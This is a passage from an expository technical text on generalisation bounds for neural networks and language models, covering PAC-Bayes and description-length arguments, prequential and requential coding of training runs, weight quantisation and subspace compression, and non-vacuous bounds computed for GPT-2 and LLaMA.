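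The PAC-Bayes bound covers the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, but most people deploy one fixed network. Lotfi and colleagues use the single-model bound partly for this reason. In 2001, John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened the PAC-Bayes bound by also using a divergence to measure the distance between training and expected error. Their version helps most when the training error is close to zero, where the square root makes the bound looser than necessary.

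### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen arrived at a similar trade-off in 1978 from data compression. His principle of minimum description length treats learning as the search for the shortest message that conveys the data. In its simplest form, the two-part code, a sender describes a model and then uses it to encode the labels, for a receiver who already has the inputs. The best model minimises the total:

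$$L(h)-\log_2 p_h(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs})$$

Suppose one classifier takes 8,000 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits per label, while another takes 60,000 bits and then 0.1 bits per label. For 50,000 pictures the totals are 33,000 and 65,000 bits, so the principle favours the simpler classifier. For a million pictures they are 508,000 and 160,000 bits, so it favours the more complicated one. The generalisation bound behaves similarly because it divides the description length by n, so more data can justify a longer description.

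The length of a message is a fact about the data at hand, so it requires no assumption that the examples are independent, but it also guarantees nothing about new examples. Minimising it does not always give the best classifier either. Langford's web page *Prediction Bounds* lists a paper in which he and Peter Grünwald showed that Bayesian and description-length methods can go wrong in classification when none of the available models matches the true source, and that more data may not fix the problem. The page also lists a result by Avrim Blum and Langford, who showed how to turn any language for jointly describing the labels of training and test inputs into an error bound.

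The term "minimum description length" causes some confusion because it refers to different methods. A standard textbook uses it for the rule of minimising the generalisation bound, a rule that Sterkenburg considers only loosely related to the methods in Rissanen's tradition. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses it for choosing the shortest predictor that agrees with all the data.

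The hard part of applying the two-part method to neural networks is designing a good code for the weights. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using a prequential code. The sender and receiver agree on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. The labels are split into blocks, and the sender encodes each block with the network trained on the blocks before it. The receiver decodes each block and trains the same network on it, so the sender never has to send the weights. The regret is the total code length minus the length of the labels when encoded with the fully trained network. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, regret and generalisation error had correlations above 0.9.

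Yang and colleagues also prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the description length of the trained weights is at most the expected regret. However, the code used to measure that length depends on the unknown source of the labels. The result gives more support for using regret as a sign of overfitting than as a guarantee for a particular network.

### Testing the premises

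The proof used three assumptions, and dropping any of them can make the bound false.

The formula assumes that the training examples are independent. If each picture in a training set of 50,000 appears ten times, the file has 500,000 entries, and for a model of 8,000 bits the added term falls from 0.24 to 0.07, even though the copies add no information. Near-duplicates and neighbouring words in a text cause a milder version of the same error.

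The new examples must also come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg's running example is a classifier that spots seabass in pictures from an underwater camera in one river. A bound computed from those pictures applies to new pictures from that camera under the same conditions, but not to pictures from a different river.

**Bounded loss.** Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss that stays within a fixed range. If the range has width Δ instead of 1, the added term grows by a factor of Δ. Without a limit, a sample can miss rare but very large losses. For example, if the loss is zero except on one example in a million, where it is 10 million, the expected loss is 10, yet about 95% of samples of 50,000 examples have a training loss of zero. Bits per token has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bounds for language models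 therefore start by capping it.

**A code fixed before the data.** The code must give each model its share of the failure probability before the sample is drawn, because the union bound adds up probabilities over the random draw of the sample. Otherwise, the trick of inventing a code that gives a chosen string the codeword 1 would work on a trained network too. With a one-bit description and 50,000 examples, the formula's added term would be only 0.007. For the network that memorised random labels, this would "guarantee" an error under 1%, although the network is wrong 90% of the time on new data.

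The code can depend partly on the data. One can choose among 1,024 codes after training by adding 10 bits to the description to identify the chosen code. One can also design the code using part of the data and compute the bound on the rest, with n reduced to the number of remaining examples. Seldin's recursive method updates the prior in a series of such steps.

Sample compression, another approach in the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, describes a model by naming a few training examples from which an agreed procedure can rebuild it. Specifying 100 examples out of 50,000 takes about 1,040 bits. The procedure doesn't use the other 49,900 examples, so they can serve as test data, and the term added to the error on them is about 0.09.

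The premise is harder to satisfy for architectures, because engineers have tuned image networks for years on the same datasets that researchers use to compute bounds. One way to allow for this is to include the architecture in the description length. Goldblum and colleagues mention a near state-of-the-art image model whose code fits in 280 characters, or 2,240 bits uncompressed. Adding these to a description of 8,000 bits would raise the term for 50,000 examples from 0.24 to 0.27.

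### Does the choice of code matter?

The formula favours models with short descriptions, but which models those are depends on the code. Geoffrey Webb raised this objection to Occam's razor in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), drawing on the philosopher Mario Bunge. If a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language used to express it, complexity looks like a poor reason to accept or reject it.

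A natural reply to the objection that description length depends on the programming language is the invariance theorem, which *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) discusses. Under this theorem, switching languages lengthens a description by at most the length of an interpreter. A 1,000-bit interpreter would raise the bound's added term for an 8,000-bit model only from 0.24 to 0.25, though a contrived language can need a far longer interpreter.

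The proof does not assume that short descriptions mark simple or plausible models. It assumes only that the shares assigned to the models add up to at most 1. Suppose one code describes a model in 8,000 bits and another describes the same model in 800,000. With 50,000 examples, the terms added to the training error are 0.24 and 2.4. Both bounds are valid, but the second is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. An unsuitable code, if fixed in advance, makes the bounds vacuous but no more likely to be false. The bound therefore gives no reason to believe that short models are more often true. It is low only when the code chosen beforehand gives a short description to a model that fits the data well.

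Sterkenburg considers the philosopher John Norton's worry that this reasoning is circular. If a preference for short descriptions helps only when the models it favours happen to be good, then Occam's razor seems to assume that the world is simple. Sterkenburg replies that a learning method is a strategy, which can be sensible without that assumption. Any guarantee over a very rich collection of models requires committing to some ordering of them and penalising the later ones. His defence, however, concerns the capacity of whole classes of models. He agrees that description length is not a robust measure of a single model's simplicity, because it changes with the language. Whether a particular code matches real data is therefore an empirical question. A non-vacuous bound from a general-purpose code that nobody tailored to a data set is evidence of a match.

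### Models without a known short description

A short description guarantees a small gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data, but a long description does not imply a large gap. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in an ordinary form and a highly compressible one. The ordinary model had a much lower error on held-out text, at 4.35 bits per token against 10.53, but a much higher bound, at 70.76 against 12.12. Its bound is vacuous because it is higher than the 15.62 bits per token that uniform guessing scores.

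In a case like this, a short description may exist that nobody has found. But a model can also generalise well without having a short description. Suppose we take a good classifier that an 8,000-bit program can express, and add a table of random yes/no answers for a million unusual inputs, which together turn up once in a billion examples. The new classifier almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits, and its added term for 50,000 examples is about 2.6. Its expected error differs from the original's by at most one in a billion.

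## Measuring the description length of a trained network

The length of any program that prints a network's weights is an upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity, so a shorter program gives a tighter bound. Researchers look for short programs by encoding either the weights themselves or the training run, which a receiver can repeat to get the same weights.

### What the message has to contain

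An upper bound on K(h) counts everything a receiver would need to make an exact copy of the trained network. This includes the weights, the architecture, the settings, any random seed, and a program that decodes the message into a network. Goldblum and colleagues put the decoding program at about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits. That is negligible compared with the size of a language model, but several times larger than the smallest compressed networks described below.

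A generalisation bound does not need to count anything the sender and receiver agreed on before seeing the data. Researchers therefore usually treat the architecture and the decoding program as shared, and report the complexity of the weights given the architecture. The message must include anything the sender chose after looking at the data. If the sender tried many seeds and kept the best, a 32-bit seed adds 32 bits. A learning rate picked from a list of 1,000 adds about 10 bits. Marking where the message ends adds about 40 bits to a million-bit message.

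### Rounding and arithmetic coding

Training software usually stores each weight in 16 or 32 bits, which is more precision than the finished network needs. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values, called levels. Some levels occur more often than others, so arithmetic coding can further shorten the list of levels assigned to the weights.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a formula for d numbers rounded to L levels:

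$$C\le \lceil d\,H\rceil + L\,(16+\lceil\log_2 d\rceil)+2$$

H is the entropy of the levels, the average of −log₂ of their frequencies. The middle term covers the levels, at 16 bits each, and a count of how often each one occurs. For example, if 1,000 weights use four levels with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Encoding each weight's level then takes 1,750 bits, the levels and counts take 104, and the last term adds 2, for a total of 1,856. At 32 bits each, the same weights would take 32,000 bits.

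Rounding the weights of a network after training harms its performance, so Lotfi and colleagues train the weights together with the levels they are rounded to. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value and so gives training no signal. They therefore compute each adjustment as though rounding left the weight as it was.

### Training in a random subspace

Rounding makes each number shorter but leaves as many numbers to send. Subspace training, which Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 to measure the difficulty of learning tasks, cuts the number of numbers. It writes the D weights of a network as

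$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw$$

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training adjusts only w. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from the seed, so the message needs only w, rounded and arithmetic-coded as above.

The size of the matrix P is a practical obstacle. With ten million weights and a subspace of 10,000 dimensions, P has 100 billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues build it from two small random matrices, each with 3,162 rows and 100 columns in this example, by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. They found that these structured matrices worked as well as fully random ones.

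Harder tasks need larger subspaces, so the sender can choose d to suit the task. With shuffled labels on CIFAR-10, no small subspace could fit the training data. When the subspace was large enough to fit the data, the compressed network was bigger than the training labels, as it must be by the counting argument for random labels.

This method produced the best bounds for image classifiers of its time. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had earlier obtained the first informative bounds at a practical scale by compressing an ordinary trained network. Its best compressed size for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was 358 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues reduced this to 46.3 kilobytes, and reduced the size for the handwritten digits of MNIST from 6.23 kilobytes to 0.38, or about 3,000 bits. The resulting upper bounds on error were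 11.6% for MNIST and 58.2% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

For ImageNet the ceiling on the error was still about 94%. By the formula for a single model, 46.3 kilobytes adds about 32 percentage points to the training error, so most of that ceiling must come from mistakes on the training images, because a network confined to so few bits doesn't learn ImageNet well.

The starting point θ₀ can be a trained network instead of a random one. For CIFAR-10, the sender and receiver can both have a network trained on ImageNet in advance, so the message describes only the change from it. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the ceiling on CIFAR-10 error to 35.1% this way. They also got 16.6% by starting from a network trained on part of the CIFAR-10 data and computing the ceiling on the rest. They give this second result little weight as an explanation of generalisation, because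 nearly all the learning happened before the message began. Testing the starting network directly on the remaining data gave a comparable guarantee.

### SubLoRA

Language models need a more flexible scheme. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a large weight matrix with few parameters by adding the product of two thin matrices to it. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while thin matrices of 768 by 4 and 4 by 768 have 6,144 between them.

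In their 2024 work on language models, Lotfi and colleagues combined this with subspace training:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw)$$

P maps the short list w to the entries of the thin matrices, and the products of these matrices determine the change in the weights. Because the entries multiply each other, the weights no longer depend linearly on w, and the same number of bits can describe a more useful set of networks. This method, SubLoRA, changes only the attention layers and the last layer. The message contains w and a few settings: the size of the subspace, the width of the thin matrices, the learning rate, the rounding levels and α, a parameter used in computing the bound.

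For GPT-2 small, the researchers picked the version of each method that gave the lowest bound. On held-out text, the highly compressible SubLoRA model described earlier scored 10.53 bits per token, compared with 11.21 for LoRA alone and 13.85 for subspace training alone. All three are far worse than the ordinary model, and the SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text. Because these description lengths belong to specially trained, much weaker networks, we can infer little from them about how far the ordinary GPT-2 small could be compressed.

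### Why codes for the weights grow with the network

Rounding after training avoids that problem because it starts with a network that people use. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used public versions of Meta's LLaMA models that a method called QuIP# had rounded to two, three or four bits per weight. These models still write good text. But at two bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 17.5 gigabytes, and this size is proportional to the number of weights regardless of what the model has learned.

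Suppose a network with a billion weights is initialised at random from a known seed and then trained on a single sentence. Rounding its weights to four bits each gives a description of 500 megabytes. But anyone with the seed, the sentence and the training program can reproduce the network exactly, so its complexity given the program is at most a few hundred bits. Rounding does not find this short description because the weights still look random after training. Encoding only the changes from the initial weights does not help much, because training usually alters nearly all of them.

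Even at one bit per weight, this code would take 125 megabytes. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) object to measuring complexity from the final weights mainly because the result grows with the number of parameters, even when most of their capacity is unused. Subspace methods avoid this direct dependence on size, but do so by restricting what the network can learn.

### Coding the training run

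The single-sentence example suggests sending the training data and letting the receiver train the network. Prequential coding, described earlier for image labels, does this efficiently by using the partly trained network to compress the data not yet sent. For a language model, the sender transmits batches of text instead of blocks of labels, and the receiver ends up with both the data and the final network.

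The message length is the sum of the network's losses on each batch, measured before it trains on that batch. This sum is the area under the curve of loss against the amount of data.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this code with several codes for the weights. The task was to send the training labels to someone who already had the pictures:

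| Code | MNIST (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model, log₂ 10 bits per label | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Published compression methods | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Random subspace, 32 bits per number | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The rows marked "over" include only the bits needed to encode the weights, not those needed to encode the labels given the network. The variational code sends weights drawn from a distribution and recovers some bits by the bits-back argument. The prequential code was the shortest on both datasets, and its networks were also the most accurate, with test accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10. The random-subspace networks reached about 90% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

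The receiver can rebuild the final network from the labels, so 45,300 bits is also an upper bound on the network's complexity given the pictures, not counting the training program and its seed. The message length depends on how well the network learns from small amounts of data. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted so poorly early on that its message became shorter than one sent without a model only after 5,000 pictures.

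### The cost of unpredictable data

Image labels are nearly determined by the pictures. Text is not determined by the text before it, and this makes the prequential code very long. If the data come from a source P*, and P_t is the network before batch t, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}]=\sum_t H(X_t)+\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_t)\big]$$

The first sum is the entropy of the data, the number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need to encode them. The second is the number of extra bits needed because the network's predictions are imperfect. If the data are a million fair coin flips and the network predicts 1/2 from the start, the second sum is zero and training cannot improve the predictions. The message is still a million bits long, although the network is very simple.

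A remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens with losses of 10, 6, 5 and 4.5 bits per token, and the final network scores 4 on the same text. The prequential message takes 25,500 bits. Encoding the text with the final network would take 16,000, which leaves 9,500 for the network. This difference is the regret defined earlier, and Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information that the weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of the final model as the area between the loss curve and the level where it flattens out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines a related quantity by subtracting the loss on a test set instead.

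The 9,500-bit difference isn't the length of any message in this procedure. All 25,500 bits encode tokens, and the receiver needs every token to repeat the training, so the sender can't leave out the 16,000 bits we subtracted. The Kraft inequality applies to the lengths of messages that a receiver can decode, so it doesn't apply here, and we can't use the difference as a compressed size in a generalisation bound.

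Yang and colleagues partly justified the subtraction with a theorem about networks that nearly fit their training labels. The theorem also requires the final network to give the labels at least as high a probability as one could infer from the weights alone, by asking which labels would have led training to those weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network. It fails for networks that fit the data badly, and it can fail for those that memorise it strongly. Of their 99 CIFAR-100 networks, three badly underfitted ones had a negative difference, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length.

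### Requential coding

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses an actual code to remove the entropy of the data. A network can usually learn from any typical batch of text from a source instead of a particular one, and sending some typical batch can take far fewer bits than sending a specified one.

The procedure uses two networks. The student is the one to be compressed. The teacher trains on real data, and only the sender has it. The sender and receiver share the student's starting weights, its training rule and a random seed. Each step then goes as follows:

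1. The student writes a numbered list of candidate batches, using random numbers generated from the seed. The receiver can generate the same list.
2. The sender compares how probable each candidate is under the teacher and under the student, and accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted candidate, and the receiver regenerates that batch from the list.
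4. Both train their copies of the student on the batch, and the teacher moves on to more real data.

After the last step the receiver has the student without having received the teacher, the real data or a single weight.

For example, suppose a language has two letters, A and B. The student gives each a probability of 1/2, while the teacher has learned that A is more common and gives it 3/4. The simplest acceptance rule, rejection sampling, always accepts A and accepts B one time in three. Half of all candidates are accepted As and a sixth are accepted Bs, so three in four accepted letters are A, matching the teacher's probability. If the seed produces B and then A, and the sender rejects the B, the message is the number 2. The receiver draws the second candidate, gets A, and trains on it.

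The cost depends on how much the two networks disagree, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the teacher from the student. For one letter here it is

$$\tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2}+\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2}\approx 0.189\text{ bits}$$

A separate number for each letter would waste most of this saving, since a codeword takes at least one bit. The sender therefore selects whole batches, using a more efficient rule than rejection sampling. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length is at most

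$$\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)+2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)\big)+5.21\Big]$$

where Q_t is the teacher and P_t the student at step t. For a batch of 1,000 independent letters, the divergence is 189 bits and the overhead about 20, so the message averages at most 209 bits. To encode 1,000 particular letters with the student's predictions, as prequential coding would, takes 1,000 bits. If the teacher and student agree completely, the divergence is zero and only the few bits of overhead remain, however random the text is. In the coin-flip example, then, requential coding would send almost nothing.

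The teacher has to perform better than the student for the student to learn, but any disagreement between them lengthens the message. Qiu and colleagues give both networks the same architecture and starting weights. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. At intervals they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it returns to its previous loss. The new teacher performs as well as the old one but is usually closer to the student.

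### How long the requential codes are

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with about 100 million parameters, each trained on two billion tokens of web text, character-level text or image pixels. For all three kinds of data, the requential code was shorter than 400 million bits, the size of the weights at four bits each, while the prequential code was longer than 3.2 billion bits, their size at 32 bits each. The requential code was also much shorter than the estimate obtained by subtracting the bits needed to encode the data from the prequential code. For compute-optimal language models, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the requential code came to about one bit per parameter.

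This length does not scale with the parameter count as it does under rounding. Qiu and colleagues found that, among networks trained to the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. They also trained networks on five billion tokens of each of four kinds of data. Uniformly random strings and simple repeating strings gave short codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. Prequential coding gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because the entropy of the data inflated all three lengths.

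To encode a message in practice, the sender has to search a number of candidates equal to about 2 to the power of the divergence. Even the toy batch of 1,000 letters requires searching about 2¹⁸⁹, or more than 10⁵⁶. Splitting the batch into 100 blocks of ten letters reduces the search to about four candidates per block, but each block adds its own overhead, which raises the upper limit on the message length to 1,016 bits, slightly worse than ordinary coding. Decoding is no harder than ordinary training, because the receiver generates only the accepted candidates.

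Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the length of the message without producing it. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect as the search, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. A generalisation bound needs only the existence of a code with a known length, so the encoder does not have to be practical. The actual length would vary around its expected value, but for a 100-million-parameter network they estimate a 99% probability that the variation is below 1% of the total.

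Measuring an existing network requires training a student to imitate it, so the code gives the description length of the student rather than of the original network. The code also grows at every step, even if the student later forgets what it learned early on. A better method might remove the forgotten information, so the true complexity could be considerably lower than one bit per parameter.

### Complexity during grokking

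Compressed sizes can also show how a network changes during training. In grokking, a network quickly fits its training examples but performs poorly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly generalises. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible equations for each operation.

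DeMoss and colleagues adapt the "apparent complexity" measure of Scott Aaronson and colleagues, who blurred a simulation of two mixing liquids before compressing it. For a network, DeMoss and colleagues replace each weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices where this saves space, round the result, and check the loss. If the loss changes by less than a set tolerance, they compress the weights with the file compressor bzip2. An automatic search repeats this with different amounts of simplification and keeps the smallest file.

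In networks trained with regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated weights), the measured complexity rose while the network memorised the training equations and fell as it began to generalise. Without regularisation, the complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. The pattern appeared at several tolerances. Compressing the raw weights with bzip2 gave files 30 to 40 times larger and nearly hid the pattern, because the files mostly encoded randomness left over from the starting weights and the training process.

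Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions we can draw. The measure describes a simplified network, whose loss can differ from the original's by up to a set tolerance (1 in the main experiments). The regularisation in those experiments also penalised the effective rank of the weight matrices, a property the compression method exploits, so some of the fall in complexity may reflect the choice of penalty. Even the smallest files were too large to give a useful generalisation bound with so few training equations.

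*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different estimator, QuBD, which rounds the weights to eight bits and separates them into eight binary arrays, one for each bit position. It cuts each array into blocks of up to four by four bits and looks up a complexity for each distinct block in a table built from the outputs of small Turing machines. The total is the sum of these values and the logarithms of the number of times each block occurs. The researchers divide this total by the value for random weights.

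On modulo-97 arithmetic, this ratio stayed high until the network generalised, then fell. In image classifiers trained on between 100 and 40,000 pictures, it fell as data and accuracy increased, reaching about 5% for the largest network. It rose again in a network that began to overfit. Nearly all the reduction was in the leading bits of the weights, and the last bits looked random.

These ratios are not description lengths in the sense of the other methods. The table has the weakness, discussed earlier, of estimates from small Turing machines. The total also leaves out where each block goes, so no receiver could rebuild the weights from it. This omission matters for large networks because only 65,536 different four-by-four blocks exist. A layer of 13.7 million bits has about 856,000 blocks, so most must be repeats, and each repeat adds almost nothing to the total even in a completely random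 layer. QuBD can therefore indicate that weights have become more regular, but its value is not an upper bound on their Kolmogorov complexity and cannot replace C(h) in a generalisation bound.

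## Bounds computed for language models

A generalisation bound requires more than a compressed size. Its proof also assumes that the loss stays within a fixed range and that the training examples are drawn independently from one source. Language modelling satisfies neither assumption, because bits per token has no upper limit and each token depends on the tokens before it. Two 2024 papers by largely the same researchers found ways round both problems. In the first, Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by slightly adjusting the model's predictions, and counted each document as one example. In the second, they counted each token as an example, which gave much lower bounds with a narrower meaning.

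### Capping the loss

Prediction smoothing mixes the model's probabilities with uniform guessing. Let p_θ be the probability that the trained model gives to the next token, V the size of the vocabulary and α a number between 0 and 1. The smoothed model h uses

$$p_h=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta+\frac{\alpha}{V}$$

Since p_θ lies between 0 and 1, p_h lies between α/V and 1 − α + α/V. The loss on any token is therefore at most log₂(V/α) and at least −log₂(1 − α + α/V). Subtracting one from the other gives the width of the interval:

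$$\Delta=\log_2\frac{V}{\alpha}+\log_2\!\Big(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{V}\Big)=\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The average loss over many tokens lies in the same interval, so Δ can serve as the range that multiplies the added term in the bound.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With α = 0.1, the loss on a token lies between 0.15 and 18.9 bits, so Δ is 18.8. If the trained model gives the actual next token a probability of one in a trillion, smoothing cuts the loss from 39.9 bits to 18.9. If the model gives that token a probability of 1/2, smoothing raises the loss from 1 bit to 1.15. Smoothing lowers the loss wherever the model did worse than uniform guessing, and raises it elsewhere by at most −log₂(1 − α).

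A smaller α adds less to the loss on ordinary tokens but widens the interval. At α = 0.0001 the added loss is negligible and Δ is 28.9. At α = 0.5 the added loss is nearly a full bit on every token that the model predicts well, and Δ falls only to 15.6. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values after training and kept the one with the lowest bound. Recording this choice adds three bits to the description of the model.

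The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original model's expected loss could still be enormous, because a sample may not contain the rare tokens to which that model gives almost no probability. This matters little in practice, since anyone who wants the guarantee can deploy the smoothed model.

### Documents as examples

Tokens on the same web page share a topic, an author and a style. If a model predicts text about cricket poorly, a single cricket report produces hundreds of high losses, and counting each as independent evidence would make the sample look far more informative than it is. Treating each document as one example avoids this, provided the documents are drawn independently.

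Counting documents instead of tokens makes the sample much smaller. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that Lotfi and colleagues used, has more than 9 billion tokens but only about eight million documents. With α = 0.1, the added term for a model of 100,000 bits is about 1.2 bits per token with eight million examples, and would be 0.04 with nine billion independent examples.

Computing the training loss on all of OpenWebText would have taken eight GPUs three days, so the researchers estimated it from a random sample of 10,000 documents, which took one GPU 45 minutes. Sampling adds a term of about 0.2 bits to the bound at a failure probability of 5%.

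They bounded bits per token and top-k error for the versions of GPT-2 small described earlier. Top-k error is the share of positions where the actual next token is not among the k tokens that the model ranks highest.

| GPT-2 small | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text | Bound on top-1 error | Bound on top-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% | 58.34% |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% | 67.26% |
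| Subspace training alone | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% | 75.95% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% | 99.80% |

The bound of 12.12 was the first non-vacuous one for a language model, but the model was very poor. A table of token frequencies, which ignores context, has a loss below 11.3 bits on the same collection, judging by a bound that Lotfi and colleagues later computed for such a table. SubLoRA's 10.53 is therefore about what a model could achieve just by knowing which words are common. The text it writes is consistent with this, and one sample includes the words "are on the the under, but the then the day".

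An experiment with shuffled text supports the same conclusion. Lotfi and colleagues randomly reordered the tokens within each training sequence, so that a model could learn which words occur together but not their order, and then recomputed the bounds. The bound on top-1 error became vacuous. The bounds on bits per token and top-100 error got worse but still beat guessing. The researchers suggest that without word order, picking the exact next token becomes extremely hard, while picking a token that suits the context stays fairly easy. A model can therefore have a non-vacuous bound in bits per token without having learned any grammar.

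Using chunks of 1,024 tokens as the examples gave nearly the same bound, 12.09. Neighbouring chunks of a long article are not independent draws from the web, so the chunk-level bound covers only chunks drawn at random from OpenWebText itself, treated as a fixed collection. The document-level bound covers new documents from wherever OpenWebText came from.

### Tokens as examples

To use all nine billion tokens, Lotfi and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Kazuoki Azuma's 1967 inequality, which allows a certain kind of dependence between the variables.

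Suppose that the text so far ends in "New" and that the source continues with "York" half the time. If a model has a loss of 1 bit on "York" and 3 bits on anything else, its expected loss on the next token is 2 bits. The actual loss is equally likely to be one bit above or one bit below that, so the difference between actual and expected loss averages zero. This average is zero after any other text too, even though the tokens depend on each other, because the expected loss already takes the earlier text into account.

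A running total of such differences is a martingale, a term that comes from gambling. Imagine someone playing a series of fair games and changing the stakes after each one in the light of the results so far. The rounds are not independent, but no history makes the next round favourable on average, so the total tends not to drift far. Azuma's inequality limits the drift when each step has a limited range, and smoothing supplies the range. For m tokens, the probability that the average difference exceeds t is at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²), which is exactly Hoeffding's limit. Sharing out the failure probability among models then works as before and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

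$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\;\le\;-\frac1m\log_2 p_h(x_{\le m})+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

Here x_{<i} is the text before token i, X_i is a fresh draw of that token from the source, and P(h) is the model's share of the failure probability. The first term on the right is the training loss. The range Δ_i may differ between tokens, and Δ̂ is the root mean square of these ranges.

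Because the ranges are separate, Lotfi and colleagues could add an output to the model that sets α for each token from the context before it. They tuned this output after training to lower the bound. The model can then smooth heavily where its predictions are uncertain and hardly at all where they are confident. They also joined the documents into one long sequence with markers between them, and used the markers to restrict each token's context to its own document.

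### Results for GPT-2 and LLaMA

With about 1,100 times as many examples, a model can have a description about 1,100 times as long for the same added term in the bound, so extreme compression is no longer worthwhile. The table gives the bounds for versions of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText.

| Compression | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.49 | 90.44% |
| Kronecker products with subspace training | 10.02 | 88.75% |
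| Kronecker products | 8.03 | 80.80% |
| LoRA, applied to more layers | 7.85 | 78.15% |
| Monarch matrices | 7.65 | 75.87% |
| Public GPT-2 small, rounded after training | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% |

Kronecker products build each weight matrix from two small ones, as described earlier for the random matrix P. Adding subspace training shortens the description but raises the bound by two bits, because the model fits the text much worse. Monarch matrices replace each weight matrix with the product of two matrices whose entries are zero outside small blocks, with a fixed reordering in between.

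The lowest bound, 7.61, comes from the GPT-2 small that OpenAI released, with its weights rounded afterwards and no special training. This model writes fluent English, and one published sample reads like a news report on omega-3 fatty acids and inflammation. The bound is still loose, at more than three bits above the 4.35 that an ordinarily trained GPT-2 small scores on held-out documents.

For Meta's LLaMA models, Lotfi and colleagues used the Amber dataset, which contains 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. The best bound is 4.28 bits per token, for LLaMA2-7B at two bits per weight, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing over its vocabulary. The bound on its top-1 error is 47.5%, so the model's first choice is guaranteed to be right more than half the time. At three and four bits per weight the bounds rise to 4.35 and 4.49, because the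 gain from more accurate weights is slightly smaller than the penalty for their extra length. Meta's conversational fine-tune of LLaMA2-7B has a bound of 4.54 at two bits, because it predicts Amber's text less well than the original.

Compression lowers the bound by about two bits per token. Seven billion weights at two bits each take 14 billion bits, which adds roughly 1.2 bits per token with α = 0.1 and 1.2 trillion tokens. The uncompressed file of 112 billion bits would add about 3.3, leaving the bound at around six bits, still far below the 14.97 for uniform guessing. At this scale, a large amount of text is therefore enough to make the bound non-vacuous, and a bound better than uniform guessing is no longer evidence that the model is simple.

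Meta has not disclosed which texts it trained LLaMA 2 on, and Amber may overlap with them only in part. The bound is valid either way, because it holds simultaneously for every model that the code can describe, regardless of how the model was produced. For any part of Amber that LLaMA 2 never trained on, however, the average loss would give a much tighter guarantee, with no term for description length.

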